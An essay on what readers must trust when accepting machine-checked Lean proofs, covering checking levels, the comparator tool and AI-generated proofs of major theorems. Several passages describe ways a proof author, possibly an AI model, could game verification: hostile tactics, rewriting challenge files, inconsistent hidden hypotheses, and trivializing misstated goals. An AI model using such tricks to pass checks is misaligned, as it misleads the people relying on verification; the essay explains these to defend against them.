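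Mark Adams, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Zero, used Flyspeck as the main example in his 2016 article on proof auditing. He argued that someone should independently check a large formalization, because its writers can make mistakes that the proof assistant won't catch. An auditor can transfer the proof to another system and inspect the final theorem, its definitions and the axioms there. The audit also covers how that system displays formulas, since the auditor has to read the theorem's statement on a screen.

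Adams designed HOL Zero with this in mind. It accepts proofs from the other HOL systems, and its printer adds the type annotations needed to avoid ambiguity. It also handles formulas in which two variables have the same name but different types, which HOL allows. Transferring a proof to HOL Zero therefore rechecks the proof and gives the auditor a second, less ambiguous display of the theorem.

Adams also keeps a public list of HOL Zero's known vulnerabilities and pays a reward for new ones. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, Hales thinks that translating a proof from HOL Light to HOL Zero would expose all the vulnerabilities he knows of. He says these vulnerabilities are "at the fringe" of some of the most reliable software ever written. After the translation, the auditor still has to trust a printer, but a misleading display would have to get past both systems, and HOL Zero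 is designed to prevent such displays.

### Reading the formula itself

A reader who doesn't want to rely on the text of a statement can ask Lean to display the formula in more detail. Several settings control how much it shows. For the misleading statement about square roots, they give the following, with some instances replaced by dots and the numerals shortened in the last row:

| Setting | What Lean shows |
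|---|---|
| default | `x ^ (1 / 2) = 1` |
| notation off | `Eq (HPow.hPow x (HDiv.hDiv 1 2)) 1` |
| types of numerals on | `x ^ ((1 : ℕ) / (2 : ℕ)) = (1 : ℝ)` |
| all arguments on | `@Eq ℝ (@HPow.hPow ℝ ℕ ℝ … x (@HDiv.hDiv ℕ ℕ ℕ … 1 2)) 1` |

Turning off notation makes the line harder to read without revealing the problem, because the types are still missing. It helps more against someone who has defined a misleading symbol, but a dishonest author could still interfere, because a Lean file can change how Lean displays formulas as well as how it parses them. According to the Lean Language Reference, some external checkers can print formulas in a raw form that changes to the parser or notation in the source file cannot affect.

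Another remedy is to rewrite the statement in a short file that imports only a trusted library, then use the tool comparator to check that the project proves the same formula. This defeats the `≠` trick because the short file doesn't contain the line that redefines the symbol. But it doesn't help with `x ^ (1 / 2)`, because the elaborator assigns the exponent the type ℕ in both files, and comparator correctly reports that the formulas match.

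The explicit formula also preserves choices that are not visible in the text. *Natural Language Specifications in Proof Assistants* (2022) proposes using Rocq's type class search to translate English sentences into formal specifications. This search is usually outside the trusted base, but its result becomes part of the proof term, so an independent checker could validate the interpretation of the English sentence too. A wrong interpretation would still lead to a wrong theorem, but someone could find evidence of the mistake in the proof term.

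One objection is that nobody can read fully explicit formulas. The Archimedean line was short, but its explicit form still took some effort to read. In abstract algebra, a single multiplication sign can hide a long chain of instances, and a one-line statement may expand to several pages. A person reading all of that may well make more mistakes than the elaborator would.

Pollack argues that reading the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem must be manageable, however long the proof, because that statement is not significantly different from the informal one. This is true of the statement in a good official syntax, but not of its fully explicit form. For Isabelle, Nipkow and Roßkopf suggest a layer of software, possibly verified, that would present the internal formulas in a readable format.

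Instead of displaying everything, readers can keep the normal display and reveal one kind of hidden information at a time. Showing only the types of numerals makes the error about square roots obvious and keeps the line readable. Someone who is unsure about a subtraction can look up only its type. This requires knowing which parts of a statement are likely to go wrong, which is easier for an experienced Lean user than for a mathematician who has never used Lean.

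A person can also avoid some of the reading by writing the claim a second way and proving the two versions equivalent, so that the kernel compares the long formulas. For example, an attempt to prove that `x ^ (1 / 2)` equals `√x` for every x ≥ 0 must fail, because at x = 4 the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The second version should avoid the notation in doubt, because two versions with the same mistake can still be equivalent.

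## What each level of checking leaves to trust

Building a Lean file runs tactics and other metaprograms, which are code that the file's author may have written. How much a reader has to trust therefore depends on who wrote the proof.

The kernel protects the reader from ordinary bugs in tactics. But a tactic can do anything a program can, so a hostile author could write one that adds unchecked theorems to the environment, changes how Lean reads the statement, or alters files on the reader's computer.

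### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if its goal is a valid proof. An honest attempt can contain mistakes and buggy tactics, but not code that clearly serves only to get around the system. Malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious category.

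It makes sense to classify an unread AI-written proof as malicious even if no model so far has tried to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent do so. But someone who hasn't read the code can't tell whether it contains a trick, and a model can learn tricks in training without anyone intending it. Unread code from a stranger belongs in the same category. Review can move a proof out of it, but nobody is going to review millions of lines.

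People don't always run the extra checks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, argues that AI-generated Lean code is a useful signal only after some tests, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on these papers.

### Check marks, axioms and replay

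The manual describes four levels of checking, each adding to the one before. At the first level, the user looks for the blue double check marks beside the theorem, or builds the file and sees no errors or warnings. This rules out a gap in the theorem's own proof, an accidental bug in a tactic, and a proof that the kernel is still checking in the background. According to the manual, this is enough for everyday work. The user still has to trust that the people who wrote the imported libraries are honest and checked what their theorems mean, and that nobody has declared and used an unsound axiom.

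At the second level, the user runs `#print axioms` and confirms that only the three standard axioms appear. This also rules out custom axioms and gaps in earlier theorems. But the command runs inside the Lean session that loaded the project, so its output is only as reliable as that session. The user still has to trust the library authors to be honest.

The third level is for theorems that got into the environment without a proper kernel check. This can happen because of a bug in how Lean processes proofs in parallel or handles imports, or because someone deliberately bypassed the kernel. Lean stores build results in `.olean` files. A separate program, lean4checker, reads the stored declarations and rechecks their proofs with the kernel. With the `--fresh` option, it also rechecks the imported libraries. Without it, the user can choose to trust some of them.

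Replaying has three limits:

- It uses the same kernel, so an error there can let a bad proof through twice.
- It trusts that the stored files have the right format, which a determined attacker could exploit.
- It comes after the build, when the author's code has already run. If that code has compromised the computer, no later check on it means much.

The manual nevertheless recommends running lean4checker automatically whenever a project changes, since it catches bugs and deters simple attacks.

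Rocq has a similar program, `rocqchk`, which rechecks compiled libraries in a separate process without running the user's tactics. It can also list the axioms and any definitions for which the author switched off a safety check. Like lean4checker, it doesn't compare the theorem with a statement that someone else wrote.

Isabelle's closest equivalent to the axiom listing is its record of oracles. An oracle is code whose results Isabelle accepts as theorems without deriving them. Isabelle tags each such theorem with the oracle's name and passes the tag on to everything derived from it, and the command `thm_oracles` lists the tags. Skipping a proof with `sorry` also leaves a tag. The record doesn't include ordinary axioms, so a reader has to look for those separately. Isabelle normally keeps no proof terms to replay, so a sceptic rebuilds the theory from its source instead.

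### How comparator works

In October 2025 Jason Rute described a growing problem on Lean's public chat forum. People were posting long proofs written partly by AI, and he worried that those from models trained by reinforcement learning might contain subtle hacks. He wanted all the code checked automatically, so that a person would only have to read the theorem's statement and its definitions. Comparator, the tool at the manual's fourth level, does roughly this. Its developers built it for the AIMO competitions, in which AI models submit proofs.

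Suppose someone wants a proof of the Archimedean property. They write a challenge file:

```
import Mathlib

theorem archimedes : ∀ x : ℝ, ∃ n : ℕ, x < n := sorry
```

They also write a short configuration file that names the theorem and lists the axioms a solution may use, normally the standard three. The solver sends back a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, the program then

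1. builds the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the build can read files but can write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder,
2. exports the resulting definitions, statements and proofs to a plain data format, again in a sandbox,
3. does the same with the solution,
4. confirms that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, and that every declaration the statement uses is the same too,
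5. searches the solution's proof and everything it depends on for axioms that are not on the list,
6. sends the solution's whole environment through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda as well if the user has switched that on.

Step 3 runs the solver's code in a sandbox because that code might otherwise rewrite the challenge file to make the challenge easier. Steps 4 to 6 take place outside the sandbox, so comparator reads the exported data and runs none of the solver's code. It doesn't load `.olean` files for the same reason, since Lean copies them straight into memory and follows the pointers in them.

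Step 4 compares only the dependencies of the statement, so the solver may define anything else for use in the proof. If the solver makes the theorem trivial by leaving out `: ℕ`, comparator rejects the solution because the two formulas differ, even though the proof is valid.

Step 5 can also reject honest work. Hellwig's theorem on the Morgan–Mullen conjecture, for example, would fail with the standard list because it depends on four more axioms. Whoever sets the task would have to add those axioms to the list and take responsibility for them.

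The export also protects users from some kernel errors, including Patrick Hulin's, which did not affect comparator according to the Lean Language Reference. The reference warns that other errors are not stopped by the export and do affect comparator unless the user also turns on an external checker.

The table shows what a reader still has to trust at each level.

| Level | Kernel | Axioms | Definitions | Statement | Build environment |
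|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check marks | Lean's kernel and its record of accepted theorems | every axiom and gap in the imports | all dependencies of the statement | that it means what the reader thinks | that no code in the project or its imports is hostile |
| Axiom listing | the same | the three standard axioms | the same | the same | the same |
| Replay with lean4checker | Lean's kernel | the three standard axioms | the same | the same | that the build did no damage and the stored files are well formed |
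| Comparator with nanoda | that Lean's kernel or nanoda is correct | the axioms on the permitted list | all dependencies of the challenge | that the challenge means what its author intended | the sandbox, the export and comparator itself |

The kernel, axiom and build columns change considerably from top to bottom, while the definitions and statement columns hardly change. Comparator helps with the statement by letting the reader study a short challenge file from a trusted person instead of searching the solver's project. But if a theorem is about a notion that Mathlib lacks, the challenge file has to define it, and someone has to check that definition.

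### Assumptions that remain with comparator

The Lean Language Reference lists five assumptions that remain even at the fourth level:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator's own code works correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all the checkers at once.
- The statement in the challenge file contains no human error and is not misleading.

Using more checkers can't test the assumption that the logic is consistent, because they all implement the same logic. The evidence for this assumption comes from consistency proofs such as Carneiro's.

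The fourth assumption is too weak as worded. In the Collatz case, which came after this version of the manual page, the two checkers had unrelated bugs (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*), so the assumption held and the check still failed. A better version, in Comparator's documentation, is that either Lean's kernel or nanoda must be correct. Users who want more confidence can run further checkers. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena and has written one himself, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of correctness.

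A user can avoid relying on the sandbox by getting the solution's build files from somewhere else, so that their computer never runs the solver's code. Otherwise they have to trust the sandbox program, the operating system and the hardware. Lean's documentation for comparator also sets conditions for the user, such as not having compiled the solution before running comparator, because the solution's code could already have changed the challenge.

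The last assumption is that the formal statement means what was intended, which the manual also mentions at each of the three lower levels. If the person who writes the challenge forgets `: ℕ`, comparator will confirm a correct proof of the trivial theorem, and both kernels will accept it. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard therefore has people review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, while comparator checks the solutions without human review.

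A challenge needs even more care if the solver supplies part of it. Suppose someone wants to know whether a conjecture is true. They leave a proposition A blank and ask for a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to A, expecting the solver to fill in True or False. But the solver can fill in the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial because every proposition is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this useless answer because it breaks no rule, so its documentation requires a further check, by a person if necessary, whenever the solver fills in a definition.

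### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too much for any person to digest. That makes it the kind of proof the manual treats as malicious until someone has checked it.

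The same day Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published results for all four levels:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file again on replay.
- nanoda accepted the full exported proof in under 28 minutes, con-leche accepted it too, and Lean4Lean accepted every compiled file.

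The axiom listing mattered here because Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string-slicing error behind the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof relied on native evaluation, which would have shown up as an extra axiom in the listing.

Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered Mathlib's definitions. Comparator was still running when he posted these results, but con-leche's own program for matching statements confirmed all five theorems. Using two separate programs to match statements makes an error in comparator's code less of a worry. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that comparator later confirmed the statement as well.

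Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so AI from the same company helped to write the proof and to test it, and it would be unwise to rely on his results alone. But according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people rebuilt the proof themselves and found no errors.

What remains is the statement. Alpöge used the definition that was already in Mathlib:

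```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is 0, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The fraction does equal one half here, because `s.re` is a real number. The condition s ≠ 1 is included because the zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics.

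A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Mathlib proves that it equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, any two functions with these properties agree everywhere except possibly at 1, which the statement excludes. A mathematician can therefore accept the definition without reading how Mathlib constructs the function.

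## The claim that only the statement needs checking

Nobody is going to read 13 million lines of Lean, so people who present such a proof tend to tell readers that they need to check only the statement. The strong form of this claim is that once a proof assistant has accepted a theorem, a reader can look at the line that states it and ignore everything else.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) comes close to claiming that only the statement needs checking. Hickey directed AI agents that designed a processor and software for it in five weeks, with Lean proofs for parts of the work, and he never reviewed a proof. "Review collapses to two questions", he writes: whether the proof checked, and whether the statement is the intended one.

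Hickey is more careful in practice than that sentence suggests. He audits the axioms behind every theorem and warns that formal statements are hard to read too. But someone who remembers only the two questions will leave out much of what the argument depends on.

### What the argument needs

Written out in full, the argument for believing a theorem after reading one line is this:

1. The kernel is sound, so the formula it accepted follows from the axioms.
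2. The axioms are acceptable, so whatever follows from them is true.
3. The line on the screen expresses the formula that the kernel checked.
4. The formula's dependencies describe the objects the reader has in mind.
5. Read with those meanings, the line makes the informal claim.
6. So the informal claim is true.

The strong form of this claim is that, assuming soundness, the reader need only judge whether the displayed statement expresses the intended theorem. It leaves out the premises about axioms, display and dependencies. Any of these can be false even when the screen shows the usual statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

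The bogus proof from Trail of Bits has the right statement and the standard definitions, but it relies on a false axiom. Loreaux's file has no bad axioms, but it redefines the power operation. The display can mislead in a simpler way than by redefining a symbol. In a discussion of AI-written proofs on Lean's forum in December 2025, Jason Rute mentioned the trick of putting inconsistent variables before the theorem. It could look like this:

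```
variable (h : 1 = 2)
include h

theorem fermat
    (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) (x y z : ℕ+) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := absurd h (by decide)
```

The first two lines add h as a hypothesis to every theorem that follows. The kernel therefore checks a formula that begins with "if 1 = 2, then", which makes it true but useless. A reader who starts at the word `theorem` sees the same text as in a file without those two lines, and the axiom listing looks normal.

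The axiom listing and comparator help with two of the dropped premises, but no software can confirm that the dependencies mean what the reader thinks. This suggests a version of the claim that does hold up:

*Suppose that an up-to-date kernel accepts a proof of S, that the proof uses only axioms the reader accepts, and that the reader has seen S itself, not just a line of text that may have produced something else. Then the reader only has to read S and its dependencies.*

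This involves more than checking the statement alone, because someone has to run the checks and the reader also has to check every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. But the reader still doesn't have to check the proof, the tactics, the lemmas, or any definition that appears only in those.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, the easy case

The claim works best when the statement is short, the definitions are old and the proof is very long. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem from August 2026 fits this description. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) gives the final statement, which differs from the traditional one only in form. The variables a, b and c are natural numbers, each assumed to be positive, and the condition on the exponent is `3 ≤ n` instead of `n > 2`.

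The statement's dependencies are the natural numbers and their order, addition and powers, all from Lean and Mathlib. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the one-line goal was the only Lean that people wrote. A team of Claude agents wrote most of the rest in eleven days, adapting 106 files from two earlier projects. The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines, including 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

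The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that splits a large proof into cards. Each card holds one theorem and, eventually, its proof. To check a card, the platform compiles its proof against only the statements of the cards it cites. This is fast but not enough on its own. If card A had a correct proof citing B, and B had a correct proof citing A, both would pass even though neither theorem had been established.

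About 25 minutes after the last card closed, one of the agents explained to the team that the platform's "Proved" mark was not yet an end-to-end check. It suggested describing the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every card the next morning, and a day later it built them all as a single Lean project, in which each theorem can use only earlier ones. That build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. The build also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the project's.

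Anthropic then ran comparator with a reference file that imports only Mathlib. It also ran nanoda with small patches for speed, which it says leave the typing rules unchanged. Both tools accepted the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads Imperial College London's project, also tried to compile the code, but his computer ran out of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) recounts that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where he compiled everything and ran comparator himself. *FLT* reports that "it checks out". The machine was Anthropic's, but the code is public and a clean build takes just under six hours on similar hardware.

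It is less clear which kernel fixes the official check included. Anthropic says the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, after which 5,672 proof files needed individual repair. It does not specify whether the new version was 4.33.0 or the patched 4.33.1, or mention a recheck after the September release of 4.34.0.

This probably matters little. Version 4.33.0 already had the fix for the Collatz bug. Of the three errors that 4.33.1 fixed, nanoda shared only the faulty test for propositions. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda accepted the bogus proof that exploited this error. A bad proof could have passed both kernels only by exploiting the same error, or by combining separate errors as the Collatz proof did. Agents trying to prove theorems in number theory are very unlikely to write such a proof by accident. Still, the proof is worth rechecking with current checkers. This would not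 require repairing the source files, because an updated nanoda can read an exported copy of the proof.

### Why a wrong definition inside the proof is harmless

Hardly anyone has read the definitions Claude wrote along the way, and some differ from those in the literature. The part of the proof about modularity shows that these definitions still cannot invalidate the final theorem.

A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would yield a Frey curve, an elliptic curve (one with a certain kind of cubic equation) built from the numbers in the counterexample. The proof shows that this curve is modular, which means roughly that it matches a highly symmetric function called a modular form, and then derives a contradiction from that form.

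Asher used AI agents to compare the Lean definitions with the papers that the proof follows. In the main exposition, by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, an elliptic curve is modular if it meets one of several equivalent geometric conditions, such as having a non-constant map to it from a certain standard curve. In Lean, a curve is modular if some modular form has coefficients that agree with counts of points on the curve for all but finitely many primes. Deriving the geometric conditions from Lean's condition requires a further theorem, which Asher did not find in the project.

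Let M be the property that Lean's definition actually describes, whether or not it deserves the name "modular". The kernel has checked proofs of two things:

- If there is a counterexample, its Frey curve has property M.
- If there is a counterexample, its Frey curve does not have property M.

Together the two proofs show that there is no counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, whatever M is. A wrong definition of M can move the difficulty from one proof to the other, but it can't remove it. If Claude had mistakenly defined M so that every curve had it, the first proof would be trivial, but the second would be as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem, because it would have to show that Frey curves don't exist. If no curve had M, all the difficulty would be in the first proof.

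The same reasoning applies to lemmas. Claude agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them and caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample. These reviews saved effort, since no agent can prove a false lemma, but the final theorem's correctness didn't depend on them.

Readers also don't need to check that the parts of the proof fit together. According to Xena, the argument about Frey curves works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formalization covers the odd regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37. A referee would have to confirm that these parts leave no exponent out and that somebody has dealt with the exponent 4. A reader of the Lean statement doesn't need to, because the statement covers every n from 3 upwards and the kernel would have rejected a proof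 with a missing case.

None of this protects someone who wants to use an intermediate result. The project's theorems named after Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, Langlands and Tunnell are restricted versions, and according to its documentation none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Some are weaker than they look. Any theorem that is only about Frey curves of this kind is vacuously true, because no such curves exist. Anyone who cites such a theorem is relying on a new S, with new dependencies that they have to read.

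### When the statement needs new definitions

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, and the theorem lists all of them: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so the statement relies on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from that library, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions.

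Checking only the statement still saves a great deal of effort, because it means reading 5,600 lines instead of 250,000. But somebody has to read those 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it.

A machine-checked proof can be evidence that the definitions in its statement are right, although this sounds circular. Suppose the theorem states, as it usually does, that every finite simple group is isomorphic to one on the list. If a mistake in the definition of one sporadic group made it describe another group, the true group would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and nobody could prove it with a sound kernel. The proof is therefore good evidence that no group is missing.

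The proof is much weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra. If one of the definitions were so loose that it covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial. A milder mistake might add a few wrong groups, and the theorem would still be true. To rule this out, someone could prove that each group on the list is simple and has the order given in the literature.

Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes even more preparation. A proposed Lean version of the statement depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. It has no proof yet, so it lacks even the indirect evidence that Axiom's theorem has. If an AI model proved this version, someone would first have to check whether the Lean statement matches the Hodge conjecture.

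### Statements that are easier than the problem

In a post available on hackers.pub, Terence Tao warns that an AI-generated Lean certificate can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" without expert supervision. One of his reasons is that a subtle error in the statement may let a prover establish it on a technicality.

It is easy to see how this could happen with an open problem. Erdős and Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, the fraction 4/n is a sum 1/x + 1/y + 1/z with x, y and z positive whole numbers. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Someone might write this in Lean as follows:

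```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

Every number here is a natural number, so Lean rounds each fraction down. If n is at least 5, then 4/n is 0, and x = y = z = 2 works because 1/2 is also 0. If n is 3 or 4, then 4/n is 1, and x = 1, y = z = 2 works. If n is 2, then 4/n is 2, and x = y = 1, z = 2 works. This proves the Lean statement in a few lines, but we learn nothing about the conjecture from it.

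A false misstatement causes less trouble than a true one. A version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0 compiles as a statement, but any attempt to prove it will fail. Only true misstatements end up with proofs, and they are often much easier to prove than the original problem.

Mistakes in formal statements matter a lot when people run AI provers on large collections of open problems. Suppose a collection has 1,000 problems, mistakes have made 20 of them trivial, and a prover can solve those 20 and 1% of the rest. It will report about 30 solutions, and two thirds of them will be worthless, even though only 2% of the statements were wrong. A person should therefore reread the statement after a proof arrives, even if someone checked it carefully before.

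A theorem can also fall short of the problem because it has a hypothesis. In May 2026, people asked whether anyone had formalized an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. Less than a week later, the company Logical Intelligence sent Buzzard a Lean version of the entire paper. He and his colleague Thomas Browning found that it proved the counterexample only under the assumption that a certain deep theorem of number theory holds (his account is quoted at skybrian-links.exe.xyz). The paper relied on that theorem too, so the formalization was faithful. But it would have been an overstatement to say that the counterexample was verified in Lean, and only someone who read the hypotheses would have known.

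Sometimes the Lean theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, Xena estimates that about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in its own right, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code that compiled might easily have assumed that it covered the conjecture.

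### A verified compression library

Programs raise a further problem, because people want to run them as well as know theorems about them. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is, in simplified notation,

```
size data < 2 ^ 30 →
  decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

The theorem is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. A reader can use this theorem without understanding the code of `compress`, even though the theorem depends on it, because the theorem is about that function however it works.

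The theorem would still be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that the output is smaller or that other programs can read it. Other proofs in lean-zip cover parts of the format. The theorem also applies only to data that `compress` produced, but an attacker can send any file.

Kiran Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip before having a Claude agent attack the code, so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran lean-zip more than 105 million times using 16 fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other programs to make them fail. Gopinathan reports two bugs.

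One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose contents were recorded as several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program handles such a file without trouble. The proofs in lean-zip were all correct, but none of its theorems involves the archive reader, so they did not rule out this bug.

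The other bug was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them, which the program's Lean definition doesn't allow for. The round-trip theorem is still true of the mathematical functions, but a user who relies on it when running the compiled program also has to assume that the compiler and the runtime carry out the definitions faithfully.

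The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code itself. This is impressive, but it is only partly a success for the proofs. In its summary, the agent attributed this to Lean's type system, which also protects unverified Lean code.

People describing verified systems should say where the verified part ends, as Hickey does. In the first processor design he submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (32%), which each store one bit, came from descriptions that Lean's kernel had checked. AI agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614. Someone told only that the chip had machine-checked proofs would probably guess a much higher share.

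### The social-process objection

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. If they were right, ignoring the proof seems to mean skipping what justifies belief in the theorem. Pollack replied that people can scrutinize the checkers instead, and in 2026 people did so on a large scale.

Mathematicians still seem to want proofs they can read. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The original version was verified in Lean, and a shorter one was not. According to Coretto, the number theorists who examined the result put the verified version aside and studied the shorter one. He cites a distinction by De Toffoli and Duede between proof in the logical sense, which a kernel checks, and proof in the intelligible sense, which a mathematician can follow.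 An AI-written proof can pass the kernel's check without being one a mathematician can follow.

This is a good reason to keep writing readable proofs, but it doesn't refute the claim, which is about what a person must check to know that a theorem is true. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the mathematics from the formalization. A mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true should read Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

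Human readers also miss errors and unstated assumptions. OpenAI has had to retract three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Coretto formalized five classical results in statistics and identified 32 mathematical conditions that their proofs use. The sources he cites state 22 of these and assume 9 without saying so. The remaining condition exposed a gap in a standard argument, which applies the law of large numbers at a point that depends on the data, although the usual version of the law covers only points fixed in advance. Statisticians know how to fill this gap, but people had been citing the law as though it applied directly. The step would not check in Lean until someone supplied the missing justification.

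The objection is much stronger for definitions. Years of heavy use support Mathlib's definition of the natural numbers, but nobody has used Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups that much. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that belief in a theorem rests partly on a social process. For a machine-checked theorem, that process can skip the proof but must still cover the statement and everything it depends on.

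### How much expertise a statement requires

Another objection is that reading a statement well may take as much expertise as reading a proof. If so, having only the statement to read doesn't make theorems easier for outsiders to check.

Experts can disagree about what a formal statement establishes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force, and released a Lean formalization with it. Coretto reports that Bastounis and colleagues argued that the Lean theorem establishes less than the paper claims, an objection that does not depend on a fault in the kernel.

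Statements are often hard to check because of small details. "For every x and every error ε there is an N that works" and "for every ε there is an N that works for every x" differ only in the order of the quantifiers, but mathematicians treat them as different properties. Someone who can't tell them apart can't judge a theorem in analysis by reading its statement. In Coretto's five formalizations, most of the effort went into settling such details, including the order of the quantifiers and the choice of norm.

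Understanding a theorem's statement usually takes less knowledge than proving it. A bright teenager can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, while very few professional mathematicians could referee Wiles's proof. The work of checking statements is also easier to share, because once experts have checked a definition, anyone can use it in later statements. A referee who has checked one long proof has to start again with the next.

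Hickey's method can make the reading easier. Along with a theorem S, his agents write a certificate, which is a simpler statement S′ with a kernel-checked proof that S implies S′. Since the kernel has accepted proofs of both S and the implication, S′ is a theorem too. A reader can therefore study S′ without looking at S, and S′ is still true even if S contains a strange definition. Hickey points out that S′ may be weaker than what the agents proved, but never stronger.

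S′ may be much weaker than the full theorem. For example, the classification of finite simple groups implies that every simple group with 60 elements is a copy of the group of rotations of an icosahedron. That certificate would be short and easy to read, and a dozen more like it would be a useful test of the definitions. But a misstated classification could pass all of them, so a reader who wants the full theorem still needs someone to have read the 5,600 lines.
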